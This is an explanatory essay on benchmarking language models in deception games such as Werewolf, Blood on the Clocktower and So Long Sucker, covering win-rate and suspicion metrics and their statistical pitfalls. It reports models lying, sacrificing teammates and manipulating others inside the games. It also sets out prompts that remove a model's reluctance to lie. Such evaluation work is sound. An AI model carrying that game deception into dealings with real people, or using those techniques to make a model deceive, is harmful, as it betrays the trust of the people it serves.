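*Even More Deception* (2026) gives the rules of a typical version of Werewolf. The software secretly assigns the roles, and only the werewolves learn who their partners are. Each night, the werewolves choose a victim. One villager, the Doctor, picks a player to protect, and another, the Seer, learns the role of a player they pick. In the morning, the moderator announces any death but not the dead player's role. The survivors then talk and vote on whom to eliminate. The village wins when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number.

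Avalon replaces the killings with quests. A leader proposes a team for each quest, and Evil players try to join the team so they can make the quest fail. *AVCORP* (2026), a collection of annotated games, uses a version in which three Good players face two Evil ones and the first side to win three quests wins.

Suppose Ann truthfully announces in a game of Werewolf that she is the Seer and that she inspected Ben last night and saw a werewolf. Ben answers that he is the real Seer and that Ann is lying. From then on he has to invent an inspection for every past night that fits the deaths and votes everyone has seen. His partner has to decide, without talking to him, whether to back him or vote against him to look innocent. The villagers have to work out which Seer is real and then agree on it, because a single villager who gets it right will be outvoted.

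Hidden-role games require at least three abilities: keeping a false story consistent, recognizing when another player's story is false, and coordinating with a team. A single win rate combines all of them.

Early benchmarks mostly reported who won. Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) built *Werewolf Arena*, in which players bid for the right to speak next. Later benchmarks copied the bidding because it makes the timing of a remark part of the play. In 2025, the startup Foaster ran a Werewolf tournament in which every model played every other. Tournaments like these can show which model is ahead, but explaining why requires more detailed measures.

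### Win rates by role

The simplest of these is the *role-conditioned win rate*, the share of games a model wins in each role. Suppose two models each play as a werewolf in a quarter of their games and as a villager in the rest. The first wins 80% of its werewolf games and 40% of its villager games, while the second wins 44% and 52%. Both win 50% overall, although the second is much worse at deceiving other players.

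On Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard where two models play Blood on the Clocktower against each other in mirrored games, the top two models have almost the same rating (1747 and 1743) but different win rates on each side. Kimi K2.6 wins 76% of its games as Good and 74% as Evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro wins 88% and 58%. But they have played only 34 and 26 matches, respectively. If each match gives one game per side, the differences between the models (12 points as Good and 16 as Evil) are each only about 1.3 times their standard error, so the two models may be equally good on each side.

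Win rates for different roles are also hard to compare because the rules usually favour one side. In Secret Mafia, the six-player game that *MINDGAMES* uses, the mafia members, who take the place of werewolves, can start with a large advantage.

A high win rate as mafia may therefore reflect very little skill at lying. Suppose two of the six players are mafia, the mafia kill a villager on the first night, and everybody then votes at random. (Ignore the special roles.) Five players are left, so the vote removes a mafia member with probability 2/5. If it removes a villager instead, two mafia face two villagers and the mafia have won. After a correct first vote and another night, one mafia member faces two villagers, and the village needs a second lucky vote, with probability 1/3. The village therefore wins

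$$\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{15} \approx 13\%$$

of the time, and the mafia win the other 87% without deceiving anyone. Against this baseline, winning half of one's games as a villager would be impressive, and winning 85% as mafia would not. In the competition itself, other entrants' rule-breaking also distorted the Mafia results.

Random play gives a lower baseline for win rates. For some games, an evaluator can also compute how often each side wins when both play optimally. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) exactly solves several versions of Avalon with up to six players, although even five-player Avalon has at least $10^{56}$ information sets (the distinct situations a player can face, given what that player knows). The solution treats each side as a team that agrees on its strategy beforehand, so it is a fair benchmark for a team of identical copies of a model, but less so for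 a model playing with strangers.

Some evaluators also measure individual players. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports separate win rates for the good team and the wolves, and the number of days a player survives. Survival is a questionable measure of a villager's performance, because sensible werewolves kill the villager who is closest to finding them, so the best detective may die first.

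### Suspicion, round by round

An evaluator can measure detection directly by privately asking every player, after each discussion, how likely each of the others is to be a werewolf. As with predictions in repeated games, asking may change how the model plays, so it is safer to ask a copy of the model that takes no further part in the game.

A player's best guess tends to become more accurate over a game even if nobody learns anything. In an eight-player game with two werewolves, a villager who picks one of the seven others at random is right 29% of the time. After the werewolves kill one innocent player and the village votes out another, five others remain, and a random guess is right 40% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs to compare each round's accuracy with the chance level for that round.

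Another way to avoid the problem is to compare how much players suspect the werewolves with how much they suspect everyone else. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) did this over 100 games of Werewolf. Average suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to more than 60% over the rounds, while suspicion of the villagers and the Doctor settled around 45%. The players learned a little from the discussions, but with a gap of only about 15 points, a village could still easily vote out the wrong person.

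These curves also have a selection problem. Werewolves who lie badly get voted out early, so later rounds contain mostly better liars, and games that end quickly contribute nothing to those rounds. A rise in suspicion is more convincing if it also appears when the evaluator follows the same werewolves from round to round.

How the software combines a player's successive impressions also matters. In Mittal's *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which builds on the WOLF software, every player rates each statement for suspicion from 0 to 1, and the running score is

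$$S_t = 0.7\, s_t + 0.3\, S_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the newest rating. If a player's score is 0.5 and the next remark earns a 0.9, the score jumps to 0.78. One bland remark rated 0.2 then brings it down to 0.37. A rating keeps less than 2% of the weight after three more statements. This is a reasonable record of the latest impression, but a villager who caught a werewolf in a contradiction on day one ought to remember it for longer than that.

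Good detection doesn't guarantee a win. In Fu's *Who's the Impostor?*, three villagers receive the same secret word and a fourth player, the impostor, receives a related one. They describe their words and then vote on who is different. Over 90,720 games with nine models, impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of the time, depending on the model. Models that were better at recognising the impostor tended to have better results, with a correlation of about 0.61, but the p-value was 0.17. The large number of games does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the correlation compares only a handful of models. A model's position in the network of votes explained its influence better than its skill at recognising the impostor did. It therefore makes sense to record whom each villager suspected, whom it voted for, and whom the group eliminated. These records distinguish a model that suspects the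 right player but votes for someone else from one that votes correctly but fails to persuade the others.

### Labelling what players say

WOLF also measures deception one statement at a time. After each statement, the speaker reports whether it was deceptive, and every other player judges whether it was. WOLF distinguishes four kinds of deception: fabrication, omission, distortion and misdirection. For example, a werewolf who claims to have inspected somebody is fabricating, and one who saw the vote turn but mentions only half of what happened is omitting something.

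Agarwal and colleagues analysed 7,230 statements and found that Werewolves spoke deceptively in 31% of their turns. When other players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71 to 73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was about 52%.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If about 30% of all statements were deceptive, a player who called every statement honest would be right 70% of the time, and adding mostly correct accusations could only raise that accuracy. So either the 52% comes from a different selection of statements, or the villagers were deceptive far more often than the werewolves, which seems unlikely. Anyone reporting detection accuracy should also give the share of statements that were deceptive and the number of lies the players missed, because readers can't tell whether 52% is bad without them.

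The speaker's own label can also be wrong, because a model may misreport its lies or fail to notice that a half-truth was misleading. The game software can check some statements, such as whether a player who says "I am the Seer" is the Seer, or whether a claimed inspection took place. But it can't check remarks like "Ben seems nervous to me", which make up a good deal of Werewolf.

Detecting a lie in a hidden-role game doesn't necessarily reveal which side the liar is on. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) makes this point about Avalon, where both sides may have reasons to lie. In the standard game, a Good player called Merlin has to stay anonymous, because the Good side can lose if Evil works out who Merlin is. A player who correctly notices that Merlin is hiding something may therefore wrongly conclude that Merlin is Evil. For a test of social modelling, why a player said something is more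 interesting than what they said, but *AVCORP* argues that existing collections of labelled games record the words without connecting them to the reason.

*Avalon-ToM-Bench* (2026) breaks play in Avalon into separate tasks. An evaluator can do something similar with any recorded game by stopping it at one moment and asking who is probably Evil, what player 3 now believes about player 5, and which team the leader should propose. Every model then faces the same position, which never happens in live play. But the model doesn't play on after answering, so the test can miss that a plausible lie would be impossible to keep up in later rounds.

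The measures so far, and what can distort them:

| Ability | Possible measure | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a false story consistent | Contradictions between a player's claims and its earlier claims or public facts | A player who says little rarely contradicts itself |
| Detecting false stories | The gap between suspicion of werewolves and suspicion of others | How badly the werewolves lie |
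| Coordinating in secret | Whether hidden partners' claims and votes fit together | Copies of one model share habits |
| Persuading the group | How often the vote follows the player's accusation | The others may have agreed already |

### Blood on the Clocktower

The most striking recent results come from Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf in which every player has a role with its own power. The evil players know their teammates, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Good players collect information through their powers, but some of it may be wrong because an evil player has corrupted it or because of the game's rules. An honest player can therefore say something false, which makes statements harder to label than in Werewolf.

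In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the results of 386 games between language models, which cost him about $20,000 to run. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. The best player was GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It finished about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, the year's first flagship model, released in February, which means that Astra wins about 92% of games between the two.

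A rise like that in seven months is hard to dismiss. But the 92% isn't separate evidence, because it is calculated from the 430-point gap using the Elo formula, and the 386 games are spread over many pairings, which leaves few for any one pair. If each model takes each side equally often, Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 can't come from one role alone. To average 92%, Astra must win at least 84% of its games on each side, since it can't win more than 100% on the other.

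*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of Patel's results, reports that OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic lies in the good role, where its models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. On the evil team, the two companies' models are nearly level. OpenAI's lead therefore seems to come mainly from detecting deception. Blanco also reports that GPT-5.4, from March, started out behind Opus 4.6, and that Astra has gained 580 points on it.

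One game that Patel describes shows what the evil teams can do. Astra was playing evil, and Claude Opus 5.5 was playing good.

1. The Demon, a player called Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be.
2. An evil teammate, Alex, had the role of Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after the Baron is dead. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."
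3. Harper accused Alex in public, and the good players executed him.
4. The good team did have an Undertaker, a player who learns the role of whoever was executed. The Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron and that Harper's information was therefore real.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and went on killing the good players at night until evil won.

Alex's suggestion depended on a player he hadn't identified. He expected that an Undertaker, if there was one, would discover the truth about him, tell the others, and draw the wrong conclusion about Harper. The evil team used an honest player's accurate report as its best misleading evidence. This shows social modelling at some depth, although the idea isn't new. Mafia players call it "bussing" when someone turns on a partner to look innocent, and a model's training data may well have included the tactic. The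 part specific to this game, with the Baron's power and a possible Undertaker, is harder to attribute to memory.

The good team's mistake can be put in numbers. Suppose the village first gives Harper an even chance of being honest. An honest Investigator's accusation exposes a real evil player half the time, say, and a lying Demon gives up a real teammate only 10% of the time. After the Undertaker's report, the chance that Harper is honest is

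$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 83\%$$

But if Demons played by this opponent give up a teammate half the time, the answer stays at 50%, and the village learns nothing about Harper from the report. How far the village should trust Harper depends on how willing it thinks these opponents are to sacrifice a teammate. Copies of Opus 5.5 that had played against Astra before could have learned this if the harness had let them remember earlier games.

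In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. The village had correctly accused the Demon. One of the Demon's teammates would secretly become the new Demon if he died, so she joined the accusers. She proposed that if his execution didn't end the game, the village should next execute Harper, who claimed to be the Saint. Harper really was the Saint, and executing the Saint makes evil win immediately. Harper agreed to the deal because he was sure the game was about to end. The Demon then used his last words to remind everyone of the deal.

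Patel picked these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. He also says the games expose limits in the models' long-range strategy and reasoning. According to Blanco, the project's website has published 538 games with the reasoning of every player. Researchers could use these to count how often evil teams sacrifice a member and check whether teams that do so win more often than other teams. A sacrifice leaves the team with one fewer player, and a model that makes one in every game might be giving up players without good reason.

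### Unwilling or unable to lie

The evil players in the games Patel describes lie outright, but an evaluator can't assume that every model will be willing to do so. Developers train many models to be honest, and a model that declines to lie in a game will lose as a werewolf for a reason unrelated to its ability.

Consider how often a model succeeds in deceiving others when the situation calls for a lie:

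$$P(\text{deceives}) = P(\text{lies}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{lies})$$

A model that lies on 30% of these occasions and is believed 80% of the time succeeds on 24% of them, as does one that lies on 80% and is believed 30% of the time. Both would get the same score, although the first looks unwilling to lie and the second looks bad at it. Comparing the two rates separately still isn't quite fair, because the first model may lie only when lying is easy, and its 80% would probably fall if it had to lie more often.

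Evaluators also need to choose carefully when to measure deception, because a werewolf doesn't have to lie in every sentence. A true accusation against a careless villager may serve it better than a lie. The 31% that Agarwal and colleagues measured could therefore reflect cautious play, good play or reluctance to lie. A direct question about the werewolf's role is more informative, because an honest answer loses the game and an evasive one attracts suspicion.

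Several changes to the test can separate reluctance from inability:

- **Give permission.** Tell the model that everyone at the table has agreed to a game in which lying is allowed and expected. If it then lies more and wins more, it was holding back. Run a second version that adds general advice of the same length without mentioning lies, since any longer prompt might improve its play.
- **Ask for a lie on someone else's behalf.** Show the model a frozen position and ask what a werewolf in that seat should say. A model that writes a convincing false story for another player, and never tells one itself, has the ability.
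- **Rename everything.** Replace werewolves and villagers with the red and blue teams, and "lying" with "choosing a public signal". If the rules stay the same and the play changes, the wording mattered.
- **Compare plans with speech.** If the harness records private reasoning, look for games in which the model plans to claim a false role and then doesn't.

The first two tests together give four main patterns:

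| With permission to lie | Writing a lie for another player | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lies more, and players believe it | Convincing | It was reluctant |
| Lies more, but players catch it | Unconvincing | It was reluctant and is also a poor liar |
| Hardly lies | Convincing | It is still reluctant, and permission wasn't enough |
| Hardly lies | Unconvincing | It can't construct a good lie, or hasn't understood that it needs one |

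Which of these matters depends on the evaluator's purpose. An evaluator comparing players wants to know what happens under the normal instructions, while one worried that a model could deceive people wants to know how well it can deceive when it is willing to. An ordinary win rate as a werewolf may greatly understate that ability.

Reluctance to lie can also distort detection scores. If the werewolves in the pool refuse to claim false roles, the villagers can score well without being good at detecting deception. An evaluator measuring detection should therefore use werewolves that have already shown they will lie.

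### A player who wants to be voted out

In ordinary Werewolf, a villager can do well without thinking about what anyone wants. "Vote for whoever seems most suspicious" is a good rule because only the werewolves have something to hide. A model that has learned from its training text that guilty people hesitate can follow this rule without modelling the other players.

Mittal's *Triadic Werewolf* adds a Jester, who wins only if the others vote to exile him. If they do, the villagers and the werewolves both lose. The Jester therefore tries to look guilty, and villagers must judge whether a suspicious player is a werewolf or the Jester. The werewolves know their partner, so they can tell that any other suspicious player is either a wrongly accused villager or the Jester, and they have good reason to keep the Jester in the game.

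Each game had ten players: six ordinary villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. Mittal left out the Seer, whose inspections would have given the village reliable information. In each game, the same model played every role. Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%.

Mittal then tested whether the models were simply bad at Werewolf. When an extra villager replaced the Jester, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games. They won 35% of games with the Jester, in which the roles were also shuffled among the players. Eleven games is a small sample, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A perfect record in the two-sided game was evidently a poor guide to whether the model could cope when looking guilty was no longer a reliable sign of being a werewolf.

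Mittal goes further and treats the Jester's win rate as a direct measure of failure to reason about other players' incentives. That seems too strong for the villagers, because the Jester would sometimes win even among ideal players. Suppose two players look equally guilty, one a werewolf and the other the Jester. A villager who understands both players' goals perfectly still has only even odds of picking the werewolf, and another player dies each night the village waits.

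The werewolves' votes are better evidence. GPT-4.1's werewolves helped to vote out the Jester on the first day in 60 to 70% of games, even though werewolves lose the game if the Jester is exiled. A werewolf choosing at random among the players who aren't its partner would vote for the Jester about one time in seven. The werewolves were following the village's suspicion of the Jester.

In half of the games, the Jester could read notes from earlier games about what had worked. DeepSeek's win rate as Jester rose from 30% to 70% and Llama's from 40% to 60%. One of DeepSeek's notes was to vote against someone other than the main suspect to seem like a werewolf, but only after the main suspect was gone, so as not to look like a villager. GPT-4.1's win rate fell from 70% to 60%, and Mittal concludes that the notes hurt its performance, but with ten games per condition, the drop is only one game.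 When he reran GPT-4.1 with shuffled roles and about 30 games per condition, the Jester's win rate rose from 62.5% without notes to 93.3% with them.

These models are all old now, and the experiment would be worth repeating on stronger ones, with the werewolves told who the Jester is in some games. If they then stopped voting for him, their problem was recognising him; if they continued, they hadn't understood how his exile would hurt them.

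## Measuring the choice between immediate gain and later position

In one of Patel's Clocktower games, the evil team sacrificed Alex so that the village would trust Harper later. A Diplomacy player who breaks a promise to take a province makes the opposite trade, gaining territory now but losing an ally. To judge such choices, an evaluator has to know how much the rest of the game was worth to the player at the time. Two lines of algebra give this value in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but nobody can calculate it in a game like Civilization, so evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence there.

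### When cooperation pays

In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

Now suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another one, and that the partner cooperates until betrayed and then never again. The expected totals for a player who always cooperates and one who defects from now on are

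$$\text{cooperate: } 3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

A player who betrays gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. When δ is 0.5, the players can expect one more round on average, so the gain and the expected loss cancel out. When δ is 0.9, they can expect nine more rounds, and the expected loss is 18 points. When δ is 0.25, they can expect a third of a round, and the expected loss is 0.67 points.

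*Refundable Deposits* (2026) gives a general form of this threshold. If payoffs are scaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and defecting alone is worth 1, the chance of another round must be at least one minus the value of mutual cooperation. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is worth (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so the threshold is also 0.5. Below the threshold, cooperation fails even if the game has no fixed end.

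The threshold is higher when the partner is more forgiving. Tit for tat, a program that copies the other player's last move, lets a player defect once and then resume cooperating. This earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, so cooperation pays only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Uncertainty about the partner also raises the threshold. If a player is 80% sure that its partner would punish a betrayal forever, and otherwise expects the partner to cooperate regardless, δ must be at least 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Choosing correctly therefore depends on modelling the partner as well as on the length of the game.

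An evaluator can vary the chance of another round and see whether the model's play changes. If its partner punishes betrayal, a model that plans ahead should cooperate when the chance is well above the threshold and defect when it is well below. A model that plays the same way at 0.25 and 0.9 is probably following a habit.

### Tournaments with different chances of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran this test with the payoffs above. Most of their seven tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of two language models and ten programs, including tit for tat and the unforgiving partner from the derivation. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and then strategies gained or lost copies according to their scores. Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and up to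 20 past moves, and it had to write a reason before choosing.

The matches ended after each round with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, so the chance of another round was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The two newer models cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When the chance of another round fell below the threshold, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase. At the end, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting held the rest. Nearly all players were then defecting and earning about 1 point a round, so Gemini's copies earned much less than they would have by cooperating with each other.

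GPT-4o mini's rise to 95.7% cooperation is partly an effect of shorter matches. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves, compared with about a tenth in the longest matches. A model that opens by cooperating and retaliates when exploited will cooperate more often in short matches, because its opponents have had less time to defect. GPT-4o mini usually retaliated in the few short matches where it had the chance. Its mistake was to open by cooperating when future rounds were worth almost nothing. An evaluator can avoid this distortion by comparing only opening moves, or moves that follow the same history.

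This can't explain Gemini's change, which is too large and goes in the other direction. But the three chances are far apart, so the results don't show where between 0.25 and 0.75 Gemini switched. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

The older models differed in a similar way. As the chance of another round fell from 0.9 to 0.75, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%. Claude 3 Haiku played in only one tournament, where the chance was 0.9. It cooperated 95.8% of the time and was the most forgiving of the three families, cooperating again after 63% of the rounds in which an opponent had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these differences "strategic fingerprints", but all the models are old now, and their successors may not differ in the same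 ways.

### Whether the written reasons explain the moves

The tournaments produced almost 32,000 written reasons. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models label a tenth of them, noting whether each one mentioned how long the match might last. In the labels that both agreed on, Gemini mentioned it in 65% of its reasons when the chance of another round was 0.9, in 55% at 0.75 and in 99% at 0.25. For GPT-4o mini, the figure fell from 58% to 43% and then to 30%, though the last is only 3 reasons out of 10. (The paper also gives an overall figure of about 95% for Gemini, which is hard to square with this breakdown.)

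When the chance was 0.75, Gemini cooperated 62.5% of the time when it mentioned the length of the match and 81.6% when it didn't. Gemini may have mentioned the length mainly after an opponent had turned hostile, so this difference doesn't prove that thinking about the end made it defect.

In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, the sample contained one case in which Gemini discussed the length of the match and still cooperated. It had calculated an average length of 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Four rounds would be the average if the chance of another round were 75%, and cooperation would then be sensible. In another match, GPT-4o mini wrote that both players had always cooperated and that it would continue to do so, although its opponent had defected in the previous round.

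Payne and Alloui-Cros take these errors as evidence that the reasons shaped the moves, since a model that chose first and explained afterwards would probably have defected both times. The evidence is fairly good for Gemini, which almost never cooperated otherwise, but weaker for GPT-4o mini, which often cooperated anyway. A direct test would insert the wrong sum into other reasons and check whether the moves change.

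GPT-4o mini also gave reasons that contained no such error. In one case, it correctly wrote that the match had a 75% chance of ending, then cooperated to "foster trust" in case the match continued. Better memory or arithmetic would not have changed that choice. The model may have given too much weight to future rounds, or training may have made it less likely to defect, just as some models tend not to lie in Werewolf.

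### Later experiments on how a game ends

More recent studies have varied how much future payoffs count in other games. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a donation game and changes the discount factor, the weight a player should give to the next round's payoffs. For a player maximising its expected total, a factor of 0.5 works like a 50% chance of another round. Most models cooperated more as the factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.99, and the effect was clearest in reasoning models.

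*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested a repeated trust game with six probabilities of continuing to another round, between 0.70 and 0.95. Most models scored highest per round at 0.925, where games last about 13 rounds on average. At a higher probability, some models' scores rose and others' fell, and the ranking changed noticeably. A ranking measured at one probability may therefore not hold at another.

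*AI Arms and Influence*, Payne's nuclear crisis study, found an even sharper reversal across 21 games, some open-ended and some with a deadline. Against other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games but only 33% of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. When the two played each other, Claude won all three open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. These head-to-head results come from only six games, and the scenarios also differed in what was at stake. To isolate the deadline's effect, an evaluator would have to run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

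Whether players know when a match will end matters as much as when it ends. If both know that round 15 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in round 14 then can't secure cooperation in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Standard theory therefore predicts that two selfish players will defect throughout. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had applied this prediction to models that didn't know when the match would end. Every match lasted 15 rounds, but nobody told the models, and they cooperated about 90% of the time until the end. Steady cooperation can be rational for players who don't know when a match will stop.

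*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates the lowest chance of another round at which cooperation is rational in each of its games, and sets the actual chance higher. As a control, it pairs these random-ending games with fixed-length ones that have the same average length. If the players know the fixed length, a player that plans ahead should behave differently near the end of the fixed-length games.

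### So Long Sucker

Longer games add features the prisoner's dilemma lacks, such as a changing board, several rivals and a growing record to track. So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, is built around the timing of betrayal. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* explains that four players take turns placing coloured chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one below captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips needs another player's help to stay in. Only the last survivor wins, so every alliance has to end in betrayal. A player who betrays an ally too early loses the help it needs, but if it waits too long, the ally betrays it first.

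In January 2026, researchers had four models play 146 games against one another, followed by 16 in which Gemini 3 Flash played copies of itself. Players had three chips each in short games, which took about 17 turns, and seven in long games, which took about 54. The main result was that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, won 67% of short games but 10% of long ones, while Gemini's win rate rose from 9% to 90%.

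The headline mixes two changes, however. The short games in it were silent, and in the long ones the players could talk. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives the full breakdown:

| Model | Short, silent | Short, talking | Long, silent | Long, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
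| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-OSS's win rate fell from 67% in short games to 20% in long ones when the games were silent, and from 33% to 10% when they included talking. The reversal is still large, but talking alone halved GPT-OSS's win rate in short games. The percentages for long games are all multiples of ten, so they probably come from only ten games per column.

Apart Research concludes that the ability to deceive grows with the complexity of the game. In the talking games, Gemini manipulated others, for example by offering to look after their chips in an "alliance bank" and then keeping them. But in long games its win rate rose by 61 points without talking and by 55 with it, so deceptive messages can't be the main reason for the improvement. Gemini may have timed its betrayals better or kept better track of the chips. Playing with seven chips makes the game more complicated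 as well as longer, so comparing win rates doesn't separate the effects of complexity and length.

The results also depended heavily on the opponents. Against copies of itself, Gemini stopped offering the bank and proposed taking turns. In a later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, 605 people each played one game against three models, and the people won 88.4% of the games. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7%, about what an average model in those games would get. When a model captured a pile, it hit another model 86% of the time, compared with two thirds under random targeting, so the models wore one another down while the human waited. Only a tenth of the sessions reached the end, and people who were losing may have quit more often, which would inflate the human win rate. The researchers reply that just 0.7% of the players who quit partway had been eliminated, but a player can be losing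 long before being eliminated.

### Cattle Trade

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a card game in which four players collect sets of four animals over 50 to 60 turns. On each turn, a player either auctions a new card or makes a face-down offer for a rival's animals. The offer may contain only worthless money cards. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets. Money spent early is unavailable later, when a single card may complete a set and increase how much all the others add to the score.

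An early version of the study covered 33 games, and the current one covers 242. It tested seven inexpensive models, set to think only briefly, and three simple programs. Here are five of the ten players:

| Player | Rating | Points per coin spent | Early bids | Late bids | Auctions with a bid it couldn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 0.26 | 2.49 | 0% |
| TrackerAgent, a program | 28.7 | 1.55 | 0.06 | 1.92 | 0% |
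| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.35% |
| SetRaceAgent, a program | 27.3 | 1.46 | 0.11 | 1.55 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 2.07 | 2.08 | 1.20% |

(The bids are multiples of the value of a full set of the animal on sale.)

The best players saved early, bid high late and rarely offered money they didn't have. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid as aggressively at the start as at the end and finished last. Müller and Müller emphasize points per coin, but that measure is partly circular because its numerator is the final score, so winners tend to look efficient. The timing of bids is better evidence, though players receive more money as the game goes on, so they can all bid more later.

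Saving money for later rounds was not enough to win. DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano made high bids late in the game but completed few sets, and a program that strictly limited its spending did worse than five of the seven models. Bluffing was not consistently linked to results. In the 33-game version, players who relied on pure bluffs did worse, but in the larger version TrackerAgent made worthless offers 27% of the time and came second, while the two best models did so less than 10% of the time.

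TrackerAgent beat six of the seven models without searching ahead. It remembers every public event, estimates how much money each rival has, and takes whatever action looks best at that moment. A model can evidently do well in Cattle Trade with good bookkeeping and a few sensible rules, so a high score is weak evidence of foresight. A low score is ambiguous too. Müller and Müller warn that some failures may come from misreading numbers or losing track of the game, since the models have to read text while programs like TrackerAgent receive exact data.

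### Civilization VI

In Civilization VI, players build up a nation over 300 turns or more and can win in six ways, including through science, culture and religion. Liam Wilkinson describes one game in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026). The agent had the strongest trade network, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach, but French culture had been spreading across the map for about a hundred turns. By the time the agent noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop the spread. It destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons on turn 305, but France still won by a different route.

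This could be a failure to think ahead, but the agent may not have seen what France was doing. A person playing Civilization has a map and notifications on the screen, while the agent learns only what it asks for. Wilkinson calls the resulting blindness the "sensorium effect".

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) measured the choice between immediate gain and later position in 23 games against the game's built-in opponents. The models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, won three. Their instructions recommended checking every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of those defeats, the model didn't check at all during the last 20 turns.

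In those eight defeats, the model failed to fetch information, regardless of how good its foresight was. In the other 12, it fetched the information and still lost, perhaps because it planned badly or looked too late to change the outcome. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that checking more often would have prevented the defeats.

Each model also kept a diary of concrete intentions, such as founding a second city. Within ten turns, the models carried out between 48% and 66% of these, with half credit for partial completion. Allowing 20 turns raised the average only from 58% to 63%, so most of the shortfall wasn't due to delay. The models may have been right to drop some plans when circumstances changed, but one of the intentions they forgot was to check their rivals' progress, which rarely stops being useful.

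It is hard to tell from a win or a loss after 300 turns where a player went wrong. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, uses Civilization V and estimates each player's chance of winning at every turn. An evaluator could use these estimates to find moves where a player gives up something now but improves its chances later, and measure how often a model makes them.

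### Telling poor foresight from other failures

A player who takes a quick gain and regrets it later may not have considered the future. It may also have forgotten something, got a sum wrong, or never received the information it needed. The evaluator can test these explanations by returning to the position before the mistake and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | What it suggests if the model now chooses well |
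|---|---|
| Restate the relevant history correctly | It had forgotten or misread what happened |
| Supply the sum, such as the expected number of rounds left | Its arithmetic was wrong |
| Show the rivals' progress without being asked | It hadn't looked |
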